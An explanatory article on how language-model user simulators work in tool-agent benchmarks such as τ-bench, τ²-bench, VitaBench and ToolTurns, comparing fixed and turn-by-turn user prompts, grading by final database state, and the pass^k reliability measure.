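# Static-prompt user simulators in tool-agent benchmarks and what they miss across turns

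## How one prompt plays the user: τ-bench step by step

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation so that researchers can test a dialogue system without recruiting people. In benchmarks for customer-service agents, the simulator is now usually a large language model. It receives a written role, such as a passenger who wants to change a flight, and writes the customer's messages while the system under test writes the replies. In many benchmarks, the written role stays the same throughout the conversation. τ-bench, short for "tool-agent-user", is the best-known benchmark of this kind, and its design explains much of what such a simulated user can and cannot do.

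The tool agent is a language model that talks with a user, the customer, and calls software functions, or tools, to get a task done. It can read and change a database of orders or bookings only through these tools. The user opens with a request. The agent then either replies or calls a tool, and it may call several tools in a row before replying. Suppose a passenger wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket. Under the policy document, which contains the airline's rules, such a ticket can't be modified, but a passenger can cancel it within 24 hours of booking. The agent therefore has to offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one, then wait for an answer before it changes anything.

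The example comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 preprint by the benchmark's creators at Sierra, a company that sells conversational agents to businesses. The version for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, has the same design (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025).

### Simulated users before language models

Before language models could write the user's side of a conversation, the simplest way to test a dialogue system was to record conversations once and run the system on the stored transcripts. Yao and colleagues cite datasets of this type, including MultiWOZ, a 2018 collection of task dialogues. The user's lines in a transcript are fixed, so if the recorded agent asked for an email address and the system under test asks for a zip code, the user's next line still contains the email address.

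Early tool-use benchmarks left out the conversation. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, ToolBench and similar tests, the user gives one instruction that contains all the required information, and the model works alone from there. These tests can measure whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, but not whether it notices that an argument is missing and asks for it.

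Rule-based simulators do react to the system. In the agenda-based simulators that Schatzmann and colleagues studied in the 2000s, a program stores the user's goal as constraints and requests, keeps a stack of points still to communicate, and takes the next point from the stack based on what the system just did. This gives exact control over the simulated user, but the programmer has to foresee every kind of move the system might make. The user's moves are also symbols, so templates or a separate component must turn them into sentences.

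People hired through crowdsourcing platforms have neither limitation. They can answer whatever an agent asks, and nobody has to write rules for them. But testing agents takes a lot of conversations. Yao and colleagues ran 12 models on each of 165 tasks at least three times, which took nearly 6,000 conversations for a single table of results. They also ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times to check the tasks. Human testers would also remember how a task went the first time, so repeating it with the same person wouldn't be quite the same test.

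A language model can respond to unforeseen questions in ordinary sentences and restart the same task any number of times. With gpt-4 as the user and gpt-4o as the agent, a retail conversation cost $0.23 for the user and $0.38 for the agent in 2024, or about $70 for one pass through the retail tasks. Yao and colleagues put one pass at around $200, which is closer to the cost of three. Other researchers had already used language models to play characters in text games, simulated societies, and shopping or search sessions, but according to Yao and colleagues, none had used the simulations to measure how reliable an agent is.

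### A task as a decision process

τ-bench formally defines each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step on a world it can see only in part. The process has six components, (S, A, O, T, R, U): states, actions, observations, a transition function, a reward function and a space of instructions. A state pairs the contents of the database with the state of the user (S = S_db ⊗ S_user). An action is either a tool call or a message to the user (A = A_db ∪ A_user), and an observation is either a tool's output or the user's reply (O = O_db ∪ O_user).

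The agent sees neither half of the state directly. It learns about the database by calling tools and about the user's wishes by asking. It has the policy document from the start, in its system prompt, which is the text a language model receives before the conversation.

Each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. A language model samples the user's replies, so the user is the only part of the environment that is random by design.

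The benchmark has two domains, retail and airline, each a small imitation of a real business. The retail domain has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 product types and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools there, 7 of which can change the data. The airline domain has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has 13 tools, 6 of which can change the data.

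The tools enforce some policy rules in code. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy text. For example, the free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues removed the policy text from the agent's prompt to test how much it contributes. The success rate of gpt-4o fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent in retail, where the rules are closer to common sense.

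### What the simulated user receives and how it replies

The simulated user is a second language model, gpt-4-0613 in the original experiments. Its state consists of a system prompt and all messages exchanged with the agent so far. The system prompt contains the task instruction, which describes who the user is, what they want and what they know. The annotators write this text before the conversation starts, and the program never edits it as the message history grows.

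The user prompt adds general rules of conduct to the task instruction. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks automatically, prints a version adapted from τ-bench. Under its rules, the model should write one message at a time, give only the information that the current step needs, and use its own words rather than the instruction's. If the agent asks for a fact that the instruction does not contain, such as an order number, the model should reply that it does not remember. It should also sound natural and keep to its assigned personality. The rules form a fixed template with slots for the user's profile and the task.

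On each turn, the program appends the agent's latest message to the history and sends the model the unchanged prompt and the longer history. The model samples its reply piece by piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. At 0, the model always picks the most likely continuation. At 1.0, the value Yao and colleagues chose for the user, it picks continuations in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them. The program then passes the finished reply to the agent, which takes its next action.

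The user's state consists only of the prompt and the transcript. No variable records which facts the user has already given, how often the agent has refused, or how much patience the user has left. For any of these to affect the user's ninth message, the model has to infer them from that text when it writes the message, whereas an agenda-based simulator would look them up.

The history also leaves out the agent's tool calls and their results. The simulated user, like a real customer on a website, knows only what the agent writes to it. In one published conversation, it is instructed to play Yusuf Rossi, a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order in one go. The policy permits one exchange call per order. The agent, gpt-4o, does not mention this rule and asks for confirmation of the keyboard exchange first. The simulated user agrees, since nothing in its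 prompt or the conversation indicates that a second exchange will be impossible. The thermostat exchange then fails. Yao and colleagues count the failure against the agent, arguing that real customers do not know such policies either, so the agent has to explain them.

The simulated user also ends the conversation. Once the goal in the instruction is satisfied, the model should send a message containing only the word STOP between hash marks. The program then closes the episode and grades the agent. If the model sends this message too early, the program grades whatever the agent has done by then. Without a stop message, the conversation ends after 30 agent actions, counting both tool calls and messages.

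### Mei Davis returns a water bottle

In one example from the τ-bench paper, the task instruction makes the user Mei Davis, whose zip code is 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention both requests together. If only one of the two requests is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know the savings for both. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

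A successful run goes roughly like this. Mei states her two wishes. The retail policy requires the agent to identify her first, either by email or by name and zip code. Her instruction contains no email address, so she should give her name and zip code, and a lookup tool returns her user ID. The agent reads her orders and finds the items in one delivered order. The policy allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot grant both wishes. It searches the product catalogue for the cheapest available pet bed and office chair and calculates how much money each option would give her back. Returning the bottle would refund its price, $54.04, while the exchange would save $41.64. The agent reports both amounts and Mei chooses the return. The agent lists the details and asks for an explicit yes. After she gives it, the agent calls the return tool once, with the order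 number, the item number of the bottle and her credit card.

The program then computes the task reward as a product:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the annotators' list of actions produces, and 0 otherwise. The second factor is 1 if the agent's messages to the user contain every required piece of information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. The reward is the product of the two factors, so it is 0 if either check fails.

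An agent that carries out the exchange but doesn't return the bottle gets 0, because the final database is wrong. An agent that returns the bottle but never works out the savings on the exchange also gets 0, even though its database is correct. So does an agent that rounds the second amount to 42 dollars, because the program checks for the exact characters. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation breaks the policy, but it can still get 1 if it has stated both amounts, because the final database doesn't record whether it asked. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a reward of 1 as possibly necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. Later studies have examined the difference more closely by comparing the automatic reward with human judgement.

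The instruction for Mei Davis also shows how a fixed prompt can handle a decision that arises mid-conversation. Mei does not know at the start that she will have to choose, but the annotators did, and they wrote into the prompt that she prefers the cheaper outcome if only one is possible. A static prompt can contain as many of these branches as its author thinks of. When the conversation develops in a way the author did not foresee, the language model has to improvise.

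### Why the instruction must allow only one outcome

The database check works only if there is a single correct final database. If Mei had no preference between the return and the exchange, two valid runs could end in different states, and the program would mark one of them wrong. The task instruction therefore has to settle every choice that could affect the data. Yao and colleagues give the example of an unspecified payment method, where the simulated user may name one card in the first run and another in the second. Mei's instruction does not specify a payment method, so the single outcome must come from her account and the policy, which allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

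The annotators wrote a first version of each instruction, then repeatedly ran a gpt-4-turbo agent against the simulated user, read the conversation for ambiguities, and revised the text until they were certain that none remained. For the retail tasks, they then checked every task with a zero or low success rate over its 40 or more runs, because a task that is never solved may have a faulty instruction or answer.

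This work lets a program grade the result instantly by comparing two databases and searching for a few strings, no matter how the simulated user phrases the request, what order the agent asks its questions in, or how many read-only tools it calls. The grading needs no human judge and always gives the same verdict for the same conversation. Few other methods of evaluating open conversation have both properties.

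Because each task needs a single defensible outcome, the user can't be a customer who has not yet decided how to pay, or who would accept either of two lamps. The user's messages can sound undecided, but the prompt has to settle the choice before it affects the database. Yao and colleagues also mention a possible bias from using one particular agent to tune the user's prompts. In addition, a check that starts from failed tasks is better at finding answers that are too strict than answers that are too lenient.

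The loop did not catch every error. Researchers at Princeton University run a public leaderboard for agents, and its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes answer keys with wrong passenger details, answers that require a cancellation the policy forbids, ambiguous descriptions, and requests that refer to dates already past. The best accuracy is 58.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 83.1 percent on the 26 without known problems. Much of the apparent agent failure on the airline tasks was therefore probably due to flawed tasks.

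The simulated user can also cause failures, for instance by inventing a fact or misdirecting the agent. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed retail conversations by hand and traced 36 to the agent and 4 to a typo or an ambiguity in the user's instruction, which they then corrected. For the airline tasks, they compared four ways of producing the user's replies. The plain method samples a reply directly. In "react", the model first writes out its reasoning. In "verify", a second model call checks each reply and asks for a new one if it is unsatisfactory. In "reflection", the model revises its reply until it passes the same check. In samples of 50 failed conversations per method, the user caused between 2 and 4 percent of the errors.

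That share is low, but it rests on one or two conversations in each sample, and the samples include only failed conversations. If a simulated user makes a task too easy, say by volunteering a detail the agent should have asked for, the run is likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample.

### Counting repeated successes: pass^k

A business that deploys an agent needs it to work every time, and an average success rate does not show whether it does. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. If the agent has succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for one task is

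pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The benchmark then averages this fraction over the tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task, pass^1 is 6/8 = 0.75, the ordinary success rate. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 contain two successes, so pass^2 = 15/28 ≈ 0.54. Of the 70 possible groups of four, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 = 15/70 ≈ 0.21. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

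| k | pass^k (all k succeed) | pass@k (at least one succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Raising 0.75 to the power of k would give 0.56 for two runs and 0.32 for four. With only eight runs, this method overestimates on average, so the formula counts groups of runs instead.

In the original experiments, gpt-4o solved about 61 percent of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If every task had had the same 61 percent chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent, a much steeper drop. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

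A low pass^k can therefore mean either inconsistency or steady failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a measure of outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. Six successes in eight runs give 0.25. Eight failures in eight runs give 1, the maximum, because the outcome is always the same, although pass^k would be 0.

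Both measures depend on what varies between runs. In τ-bench, the task instruction, starting database and tools stay the same, and only the sampled messages differ. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1.0 for the user, so the deliberate randomness came from the simulated user. The agent's output can still vary at temperature 0 because of small numerical differences in the computation. Even so, a pass^k score from this set-up largely reflects how well an agent handles different wordings and choices from the same simulated customer.

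Some of those choices decide the outcome. In another published conversation, a customer named Mei Kovacs wants a desk lamp that is less bright than her current one, which has medium brightness. The agent offers two lamps, one of medium brightness and one of low, as if both met her request. The simulated user picks the medium one, and the reward is 0. If the model simulating the user had sampled the other item number, the conversation could have reached the expected result with no change in the agent's behaviour up to that point. Yao and colleagues classify the case as an agent error because the agent should not have offered the medium lamp. They also list it among the simulator's limitations because the user accepted the lamp without checking its features. Over several runs, such a task would lower the agent's pass^k by an amount that depends on how often the simulated user misses such details.

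### Two meanings of "static"

Authors use the word "static" in different senses, so the same benchmark can be static in one sense and dynamic in another. Yao and colleagues call the older datasets static because the conversations in them were complete before the test began. τ-bench is dynamic in this sense because each reply from the user depends on what the agent has just written. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, where they credit the τ-bench series with replacing static sets of prompts with simulators that give "dynamic user inputs".

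The other sense concerns the simulator's instructions. A static prompt is an instruction to the simulated user that is fixed before the dialogue starts. The dialogue history grows, but no program changes the instruction. With a dynamic prompt, a program rewrites parts of the instruction between turns according to the state of the dialogue. For example, it might remove a fact that the user has already given or insert a new wish at turn six. τ-bench has a static prompt, so its user is static in this sense and dynamic in the other. The user's messages respond to the agent, but the user's goal, knowledge and character stay as the annotators wrote them.

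The word "static" also has a looser use. On its *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* page, Sierra describes the benchmark as evolving from something static into "a living framework", by which it means published conversation records and outside contributions. This description does not refer to the simulated user.

### Scores since 2024

In mid-2024 the best agent, gpt-4o, solved 61.2 percent of the retail tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks, while gpt-3.5-turbo solved 20.0 and 10.8 percent. By October of that year a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 69.2 percent in retail and 46.0 percent in airline, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Code and Data for Tau-Bench*, a copy of the project's documentation. The model's pass^4 scores were 46.2 and 22.5 percent. An undated post by Sierra, apparently from 2025, puts the best models above 80 percent in retail for a single run. On the unrepaired airline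 tasks, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page shows no 2025 model above 56 percent, which is less surprising given the 24 faulty tasks.

Scores in 2026 are higher, often on corrected versions of the tasks. In March, Sierra announced corrections to its earlier airline, retail and telecom tasks with *𝜏³-Bench* and reported that text agents with reasoning reach about 85 percent. Meta's Muse Glimmer averaged 87.1 percent in retail over four runs in Meta's own test of October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page. Steel.dev, which also collects scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.3 percent on a corrected set of airline tasks, from a single run through Anthropic's own service. The same model scored 76.7 percent through Google's service and 74.7 percent through Microsoft's, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

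Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of model releases had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Princeton's page for the 26 sound airline tasks shows that accuracy and consistency can diverge. One agent has 83.1 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.77, while another has 78.5 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of only 0.50.

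Comparisons across years are also weakened because the model playing the customer has changed along with the agents. The 2024 paper used gpt-4-0613 as the user. The project's code soon made gpt-4o the default, and some of the scores on Steel.dev come from conversations with GPT-5.2 as the user. The task instructions may be nearly the same, but a different model reads them and decides what to write. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which studied the retail tasks, concluded that user simulation "lacks robustness". The rise from 61 to 87 percent in retail is far too large for the change of customer to be the likely main cause, but the choice of simulated user could determine which of two agents a few points apart scores higher.

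## Which benchmarks keep one prompt and which change it

τ-bench's user prompt, which *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reprints, stays the same throughout a conversation. Many other benchmarks publish their user prompts too, so it is possible to sort them by asking which parts of the instructions a program fills in or replaces after the first message. In some benchmarks it replaces nothing. In others it chooses between several prompts, and in a few it writes new text into the prompt on every turn.

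Whether a benchmark changes the user simulator's prompt between turns is easier to tell from the published prompt than from the word "dynamic" in the paper's main text, because "dynamic" can also refer to users with moods or to databases that change during a task.

### Prewritten user messages

The least flexible simulated users send prewritten requests in a fixed order, as in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, added in its third version. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as stable and reproducible, but points out that such a user can hardly respond to the agent's questions. ToolTalk, a set of 78 annotated conversations, also fixes the user's turns, though the program actually executes the agent's tool calls.

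A benchmark can also combine a script with a simulator. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox-bench, a test of business workflows in which the program replays the opening request word for word and a language model then writes up to ten more user turns. Every agent therefore starts from the same message, and later messages can still answer its questions. The agent has to end the conversation because the simulator can't, whereas in τ-bench the user decides when the task is finished.

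### One prompt for the whole conversation

STT-Arena, by Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), is a dynamic benchmark with a static user. In its 227 tasks, the environment changes while the agent works. For example, prices may shift when the agent is about to book the cheapest flight, so it has to notice the change and choose again. The program applies each change as soon as the state of the environment meets that change's trigger condition.

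The simulated user takes no part in any of this. Its prompt has five short rules: reply in plain language, stay consistent with its profile and earlier statements, invent nothing, reveal withheld details only when the agent asks for them directly, and send a completion signal once the task is fully satisfied. The agent reaches the user through a tool called chat_with_user. The user cannot see the flight prices, so it learns of the change only if the agent mentions it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model that Hui and colleagues tested, solved 35.4 percent of the tasks, but this score mostly reflects how well agents replan, not how well they handle a changing customer.

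*VitaBench* (2025), from the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, has 400 tasks in food delivery, restaurant and other local services, and travel booking. It keeps one user prompt throughout a conversation. This is less obvious than in other cases because *VitaBench* lists "dynamic engagement levels" among its users' traits, such as a user becoming less willing to respond when the agent repeats itself. The published prompt has two slots, one for the persona and one for the instructions, and a fixed rule for impatience: if the agent asks the same already answered question three times, the user should show impatience and refuse to answer. No program counts the repetitions or adjusts the prompt, so the model has to detect the repetitions from the transcript.

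Dynamic engagement in VitaBench is therefore a rule inside a static prompt. VitaBench also tests how much the users' characters matter by removing their personas and behavioural traits. This made relatively little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 and more to GPT-4.1-mini. Because the test removes all of these at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of the impatience rule.

AppWorld-UL also has a static prompt, but it restricts what the model can do with it. Chen and colleagues start from tasks that an agent can solve alone in AppWorld, a simulated collection of nine everyday apps, and create gaps that only the user can fill. The instruction "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" becomes "return the shirt I bought last week", for example, and the order history now contains several recent shirts. The missing fact goes into the user's knowledge set, a list of question–answer pairs:

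K = {(q₁, a₁), (q₂, a₂), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}

On each turn, the model receives this set, the task instruction and the conversation so far. It checks whether the agent's question matches one of the pairs. If so, it paraphrases the stored answer. Otherwise, it deflects, for instance with "Please decide it yourself". Because the model identifies the pairs it has used, a program can check whether the agent asked for everything it needed.

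Some of the answers change the user's goal. If the agent finds that the larger shirt is sold out, for example, the user may decide to keep the original one. This looks like a change of mind to the agent, but the alternative was in the knowledge set from the start. The design works well for gaps the authors created on purpose, but less well when an agent asks a sensible question that isn't on the list, because the user has no preference to offer.

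Chen and colleagues built 516 tasks this way. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6 percent of them and GPT-5.5 solved 41.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 received the missing knowledge in advance, its score rose to 78.1 percent, so getting information from the user accounts for much of the difficulty.

Two older benchmarks, ToolSandbox and UserBench, probably belong here as well. Both use language models as users and limit what those users know. Chen and colleagues, who treat them as the nearest predecessors of their own design, describe what the users know but not whether a program changes the prompt between turns. The placement is therefore tentative, especially for UserBench, where the agent has to uncover the user's preferences step by step.

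### Dual control in τ²-bench

In all of these benchmarks, the user can only talk. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept τ-bench's retail and airline domains in that form and added a telecom domain where the customer can also act, which they call dual control.

The agent works on the phone company's records, a database of 4 customers, 9 lines and 5 plans. It has 7 tools for reading the records and 6 for changing them. The simulated user has a mock phone with settings such as airplane mode and mobile data, and has 15 tools for reading the phone's condition and 15 for changing it. Neither side can use the other's tools. If the phone is in airplane mode, for example, the agent can't see or fix this and has to ask the user to check.

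Formally, the task becomes a decentralised version of the decision process that Yao and colleagues used for τ-bench. The state has two parts, the world and the history of the interaction (S = S_world ⊗ S_history), and the world consists of both databases:

S_world = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user

Each player has its own actions and observations. Only one player acts per turn, either by sending a message, which the other player sees, or by calling a tool, whose result only the caller sees. The databases can still affect each other. For example, when the agent enables roaming for a line in the company's records, the customer's phone becomes able to roam.

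In the telecom domain, the simulated user has a prompt and transcript, as in τ-bench, but a program also stores the phone's state and updates it after every action. When the simulated user calls a tool, the result enters its own history, so it can report facts that the prompt never contained.

The user prompt remains static, and several of its rules keep the customer dependent on the agent. The model playing the customer may call a tool only if the agent has requested the action. If the agent requests several actions at once, the model should ask for them one at a time. It must base its reports on actual tool results. Without such rules, a capable model with 30 phone tools might repair the phone itself.

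### A phone without service

In one published task, the customer is John Smith, whose phone has displayed "No Service" for the past few hours. His prompt contains this complaint, his name and his phone number. He should follow the agent's guidance but express mild frustration after the first unsuccessful attempt, and he should consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. The prompt does not mention the cause. Before the conversation starts, the program switches the phone to airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card.

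The agent identifies the customer by his phone number, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The simulated user calls a tool that reads the network status and learns that airplane mode is on, the SIM card is invalid and there is no connection. The user reports the airplane mode and the missing signal, but not the SIM card, which the agent hasn't asked about.

The agent asks the customer to turn airplane mode off. He calls the tool that does this and reports that the status bar still shows no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card. A second reading shows that the phone doesn't recognise it, so the agent asks him to remove and reinsert it. He calls another tool, the status bar shows a full 5G signal, and he thanks the agent and ends the conversation. The program checks whether the phone is connected, and the task counts as solved.

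Everything the user reported about airplane mode and the SIM card came from the phone. His frustration had to come from the prompt, and it is hard to find in this run. After the first failed attempt, he only describes what he sees and asks what to try next. The tools make the user's factual reports reliable, but how frustrated he sounds still depends on how the model interprets a static instruction.

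Barres and colleagues also use the phone to generate tasks. They wrote 15 groups of possible faults, each with functions that create a fault, repair it and test the result. A program combines faults from different groups and confirms that the problem disappears only after all the repairs. They generated 2,285 tasks this way and used 114 in the benchmark. To measure how much working through a user affects success, they also tested the agent with the phone's tools and a written summary of the problem. Having to guide the user instead lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for gpt-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. The simulated user made fewer errors in the telecom domain than in retail or airline.

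### Conditional rules in τ-Knowledge

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) moved the design to a bank. The agent has to find the relevant rules, and some of its own tools, in a collection of 698 documents. The simulated user is "flow-based", which means each task has conditional rules for what the user does next. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the user should reveal that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

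In the published examples, the simulated user's rules are ordinary sentences in the task prompt, not a program that watches the database and feeds new events to the user. One customer, Yuki Nakamura, wants to close her credit card because of the annual fee. If the agent mentions an outstanding balance, she should agree to pay it from her checking account. If the agent offers to waive the fee for a year, she should accept and keep the card, but she shouldn't ask for a waiver because she doesn't know one exists. The language model receives all of these branches at the start and determines when a condition has been met.

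Yuki's goal can therefore change during the conversation, even though nobody edits her prompt. As in τ-bench, the model playing her has to improvise where the prompt has no branch. Some customers also have their own tools, which the agent learns about from the documents, so what the user can do in the conversation depends partly on what the agent finds.

### A program that chooses the prompt

ToolTurns, by Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), uses two prompts for the simulated user. Each of its 2,620 problems begins with a deliberately vague request, such as asking when "a big game" is. The missing details, in this case NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October, are in a separate list. The agent has two special tools for addressing the user, and the program chooses the next prompt based on which tool the agent calls.

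The program gives the same language model, Qwen3-32B, one of two prompts. If the agent calls message_user to ask a question, the program uses the reply prompt, which contains the withheld details. The model should work the relevant ones into its answer without listing them all at once. If the agent calls finish to deliver an answer, the program uses the follow-up prompt, and the model invents a new request that builds on the conversation. Every dialogue has two such follow-ups.

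The follow-up prompt has the simulated user make requests that nobody wrote in advance. It also gives the model information a customer wouldn't have, because each new request must be solvable with exactly one operation from the list of available tools. Because each follow-up depends on what the agent has said, two agents that start from the same problem may face different second and third requests. Gholami and colleagues accept that the measured difficulty partly reflects the simulated user's choices.

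They also add a step that can revise the user's message after the model writes it. A second model call checks the message for eleven kinds of problem, such as repetition or invented facts, and a third call rewrites it if necessary. In a separate trial, this step rewrote 536 of 1,272 user turns. Human annotators preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs, a modest improvement. The step leaves both prompts unchanged.

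TEA-Bench, by Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), comes closer to a dynamic prompt. It tests agents that offer emotional support and can look up things like the weather or nearby parks. The simulated user has a fixed situation and one of two fixed characters, one that responds well to practical suggestions and one that first wants the agent to acknowledge its feelings. The program prompts the user model to only hint at its problem in the opening message, then normally uses a standard prompt without this restriction for the rest of the conversation.

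After every agent reply, a separate language model looks for concrete claims that neither the user's statements nor the tool results support. If it finds one, the program uses a third prompt for the next user turn. This prompt adds a "reality check" paragraph to the standard text, with a slot for a short description of the doubtful claim. The user may then ask how the agent knows this or express mild scepticism. If the agent's next reply contains no unsupported claims, the program returns to the standard prompt, and the only remaining record of the warning is whatever the user wrote about it.

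As in τ²-bench, the user receives a fact from outside the conversation, but here a program supplies it and the user checks nothing. If the detector wrongly flags a true statement, the user will doubt it. The switch also affects the score, because a language model grades the whole conversation and treats the user's reactions as its main evidence. An unsupported claim can therefore lower the agent's score because the program makes the user doubt it. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash made unsupported claims in 55 percent of its replies and scored 66.7 out of 100 for support quality. With tools, the figures were 17 percent and 77.5. Some of that gain may come from better support, and some from the program prompting the user to be sceptical in fewer turns.

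### New text on every turn

A fully dynamic prompt changes routinely. In *COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, a program updates several fields of the user's prompt at each turn. *COMPASS* explicitly contrasts this with the static prompts of τ-bench and τ²-bench. *EgoBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks seen from a first-person view, divides the simulated user among several model components. Their output includes a summary of the task's progress, which helps the component that plays the user on the next turn. *EgoBench* also uses "static" in a different sense. In its "static mode", the user states all the requirements at once and there is no further dialogue.

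*TurnFlow* (2026) gives the user a hidden state and a sequence of aims to work through before a final test question. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), the user is a colleague on a programming task. The model playing the colleague first writes a list of subtasks, then receives the agent's latest reply and the code changes before each new message. A customer in τ²-bench would have to call a tool to see such changes.

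The table below lists the benchmarks whose grading is clear enough to compare.

| Benchmark | Year | What is fixed on the user's side | What changes during the dialogue | How success is graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, multi-turn part | 2024 | All user messages | Nothing | Tool calls and resulting state |
| τ-bench | 2024 | One prompt | Transcript | Final database and required strings |
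| ToolSandbox | 2024 | Limits on the user's knowledge; probably one prompt | Transcript | Required milestones and forbidden events |
| VitaBench | 2025 | One prompt, including the impatience rule | Transcript | Model judge with a checklist |
| STT-Arena | 2026 | One prompt | Transcript; the environment changes separately | Check functions; model judge for impossible tasks |
| AppWorld-UL | 2026 | One prompt with question–answer pairs | Transcript | Tests of the final state and of the questions asked |
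| τ²-bench telecom | 2025 | One prompt and a set of phone tools | Transcript, phone and tool results | Condition of the phone |
| τ-Knowledge | 2026 | One prompt with conditional rules | Transcript; in some tasks, tools and their results | Final database |
| ToolTurns | 2026 | Two prompts and the withheld details | Choice of prompt; new requests | Model judge, request by request |
| TEA-Bench | 2026 | Three prompts, the situation and the character | Choice of prompt; description of a doubtful claim | Model judge, whole conversation |
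| SWE-DIVE | 2026 | The original programming task | Agent's reply and code changes, supplied each turn | Completion of the original task |

The grading method depends on how much the authors settle in advance. In τ-Knowledge, the prompt already contains the user's changes of mind, so a program can compare the final database with an answer key. In ToolTurns, the model invents two of the three requests during the test, so those two have no answer key and a language model has to judge the result. The judge sees only the tool results for the current request, so it may penalise an agent for correctly reusing something it found earlier. All nine agents scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request, but it is unclear how much of the decline comes from such penalties.

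Automatic comparison isn't always possible, even with a static prompt. VitaBench's tasks can have several valid solutions, so the benchmark uses a model judge with a checklist for each task, and the agent has to satisfy every item. In a test on one agent's conversations, the judge with the checklist passed 20 percent of the tasks and agreed with human verdicts on 95 percent. Without the checklist, it passed 91 percent and agreed on only 22 percent.

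## What one prompt can specify and how well the model keeps to it

Most of these benchmarks fix the user's prompt before the first message, yet some of their customers change course halfway through a conversation. This is possible because the model draws each message from a probability distribution that depends on two things:

P(uₜ | g, hₜ)

Here g is the prompt, hₜ is the conversation up to turn t, and uₜ is the user's next message. With a static prompt, g stays constant but hₜ grows, so the distribution of uₜ changes on every turn. A rule in g can refer to anything in hₜ, such as what the agent has refused or how often it has asked the same question.

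Barres and colleagues print a retail instruction from τ²-bench in which each of the user's decisions depends on a reply the agent has yet to write. The user, Ivan Hernandez, first asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to remove an air purifier from it. If the agent can't do that, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card.

A static prompt can also describe a change of attitude. In a banking task by Shi and colleagues, the simulated user, Jordan Chen, asks for four account changes in an order that the bank's rules make impossible. If the agent suggests a different order, Jordan should object that closing the old accounts first is more logical. If the agent explains the rules, Jordan should give in.

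With a dynamic prompt, the distribution becomes P(uₜ | gₜ, hₜ), where a program computes a new gₜ between turns. If the program uses only the original prompt and the transcript, the author could write the same rule into a static prompt and let the model apply it. For example, "Become impatient after two refusals" describes the same behaviour whether a program or the model counts the refusals. A static prompt can't make behaviour depend on something in neither the prompt nor the transcript, such as a random draw or an event in a hidden database, but its other limits are practical.

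### Where a fixed prompt runs out

The prompt's writer has to foresee each contingency. Suppose the agent tells Ivan, "I can't remove the purifier, but I can swap it for a cheaper model. Would you like that?" His instruction covers cancellations and gift cards, but not swaps. If the model playing Ivan replies "Sure, why not", the final database no longer matches the answer key. Barres and colleagues let the model end the conversation with a special marker if the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. This keeps the model from inventing a preference, but it also ends the test at a point where a real customer would have made a decision.

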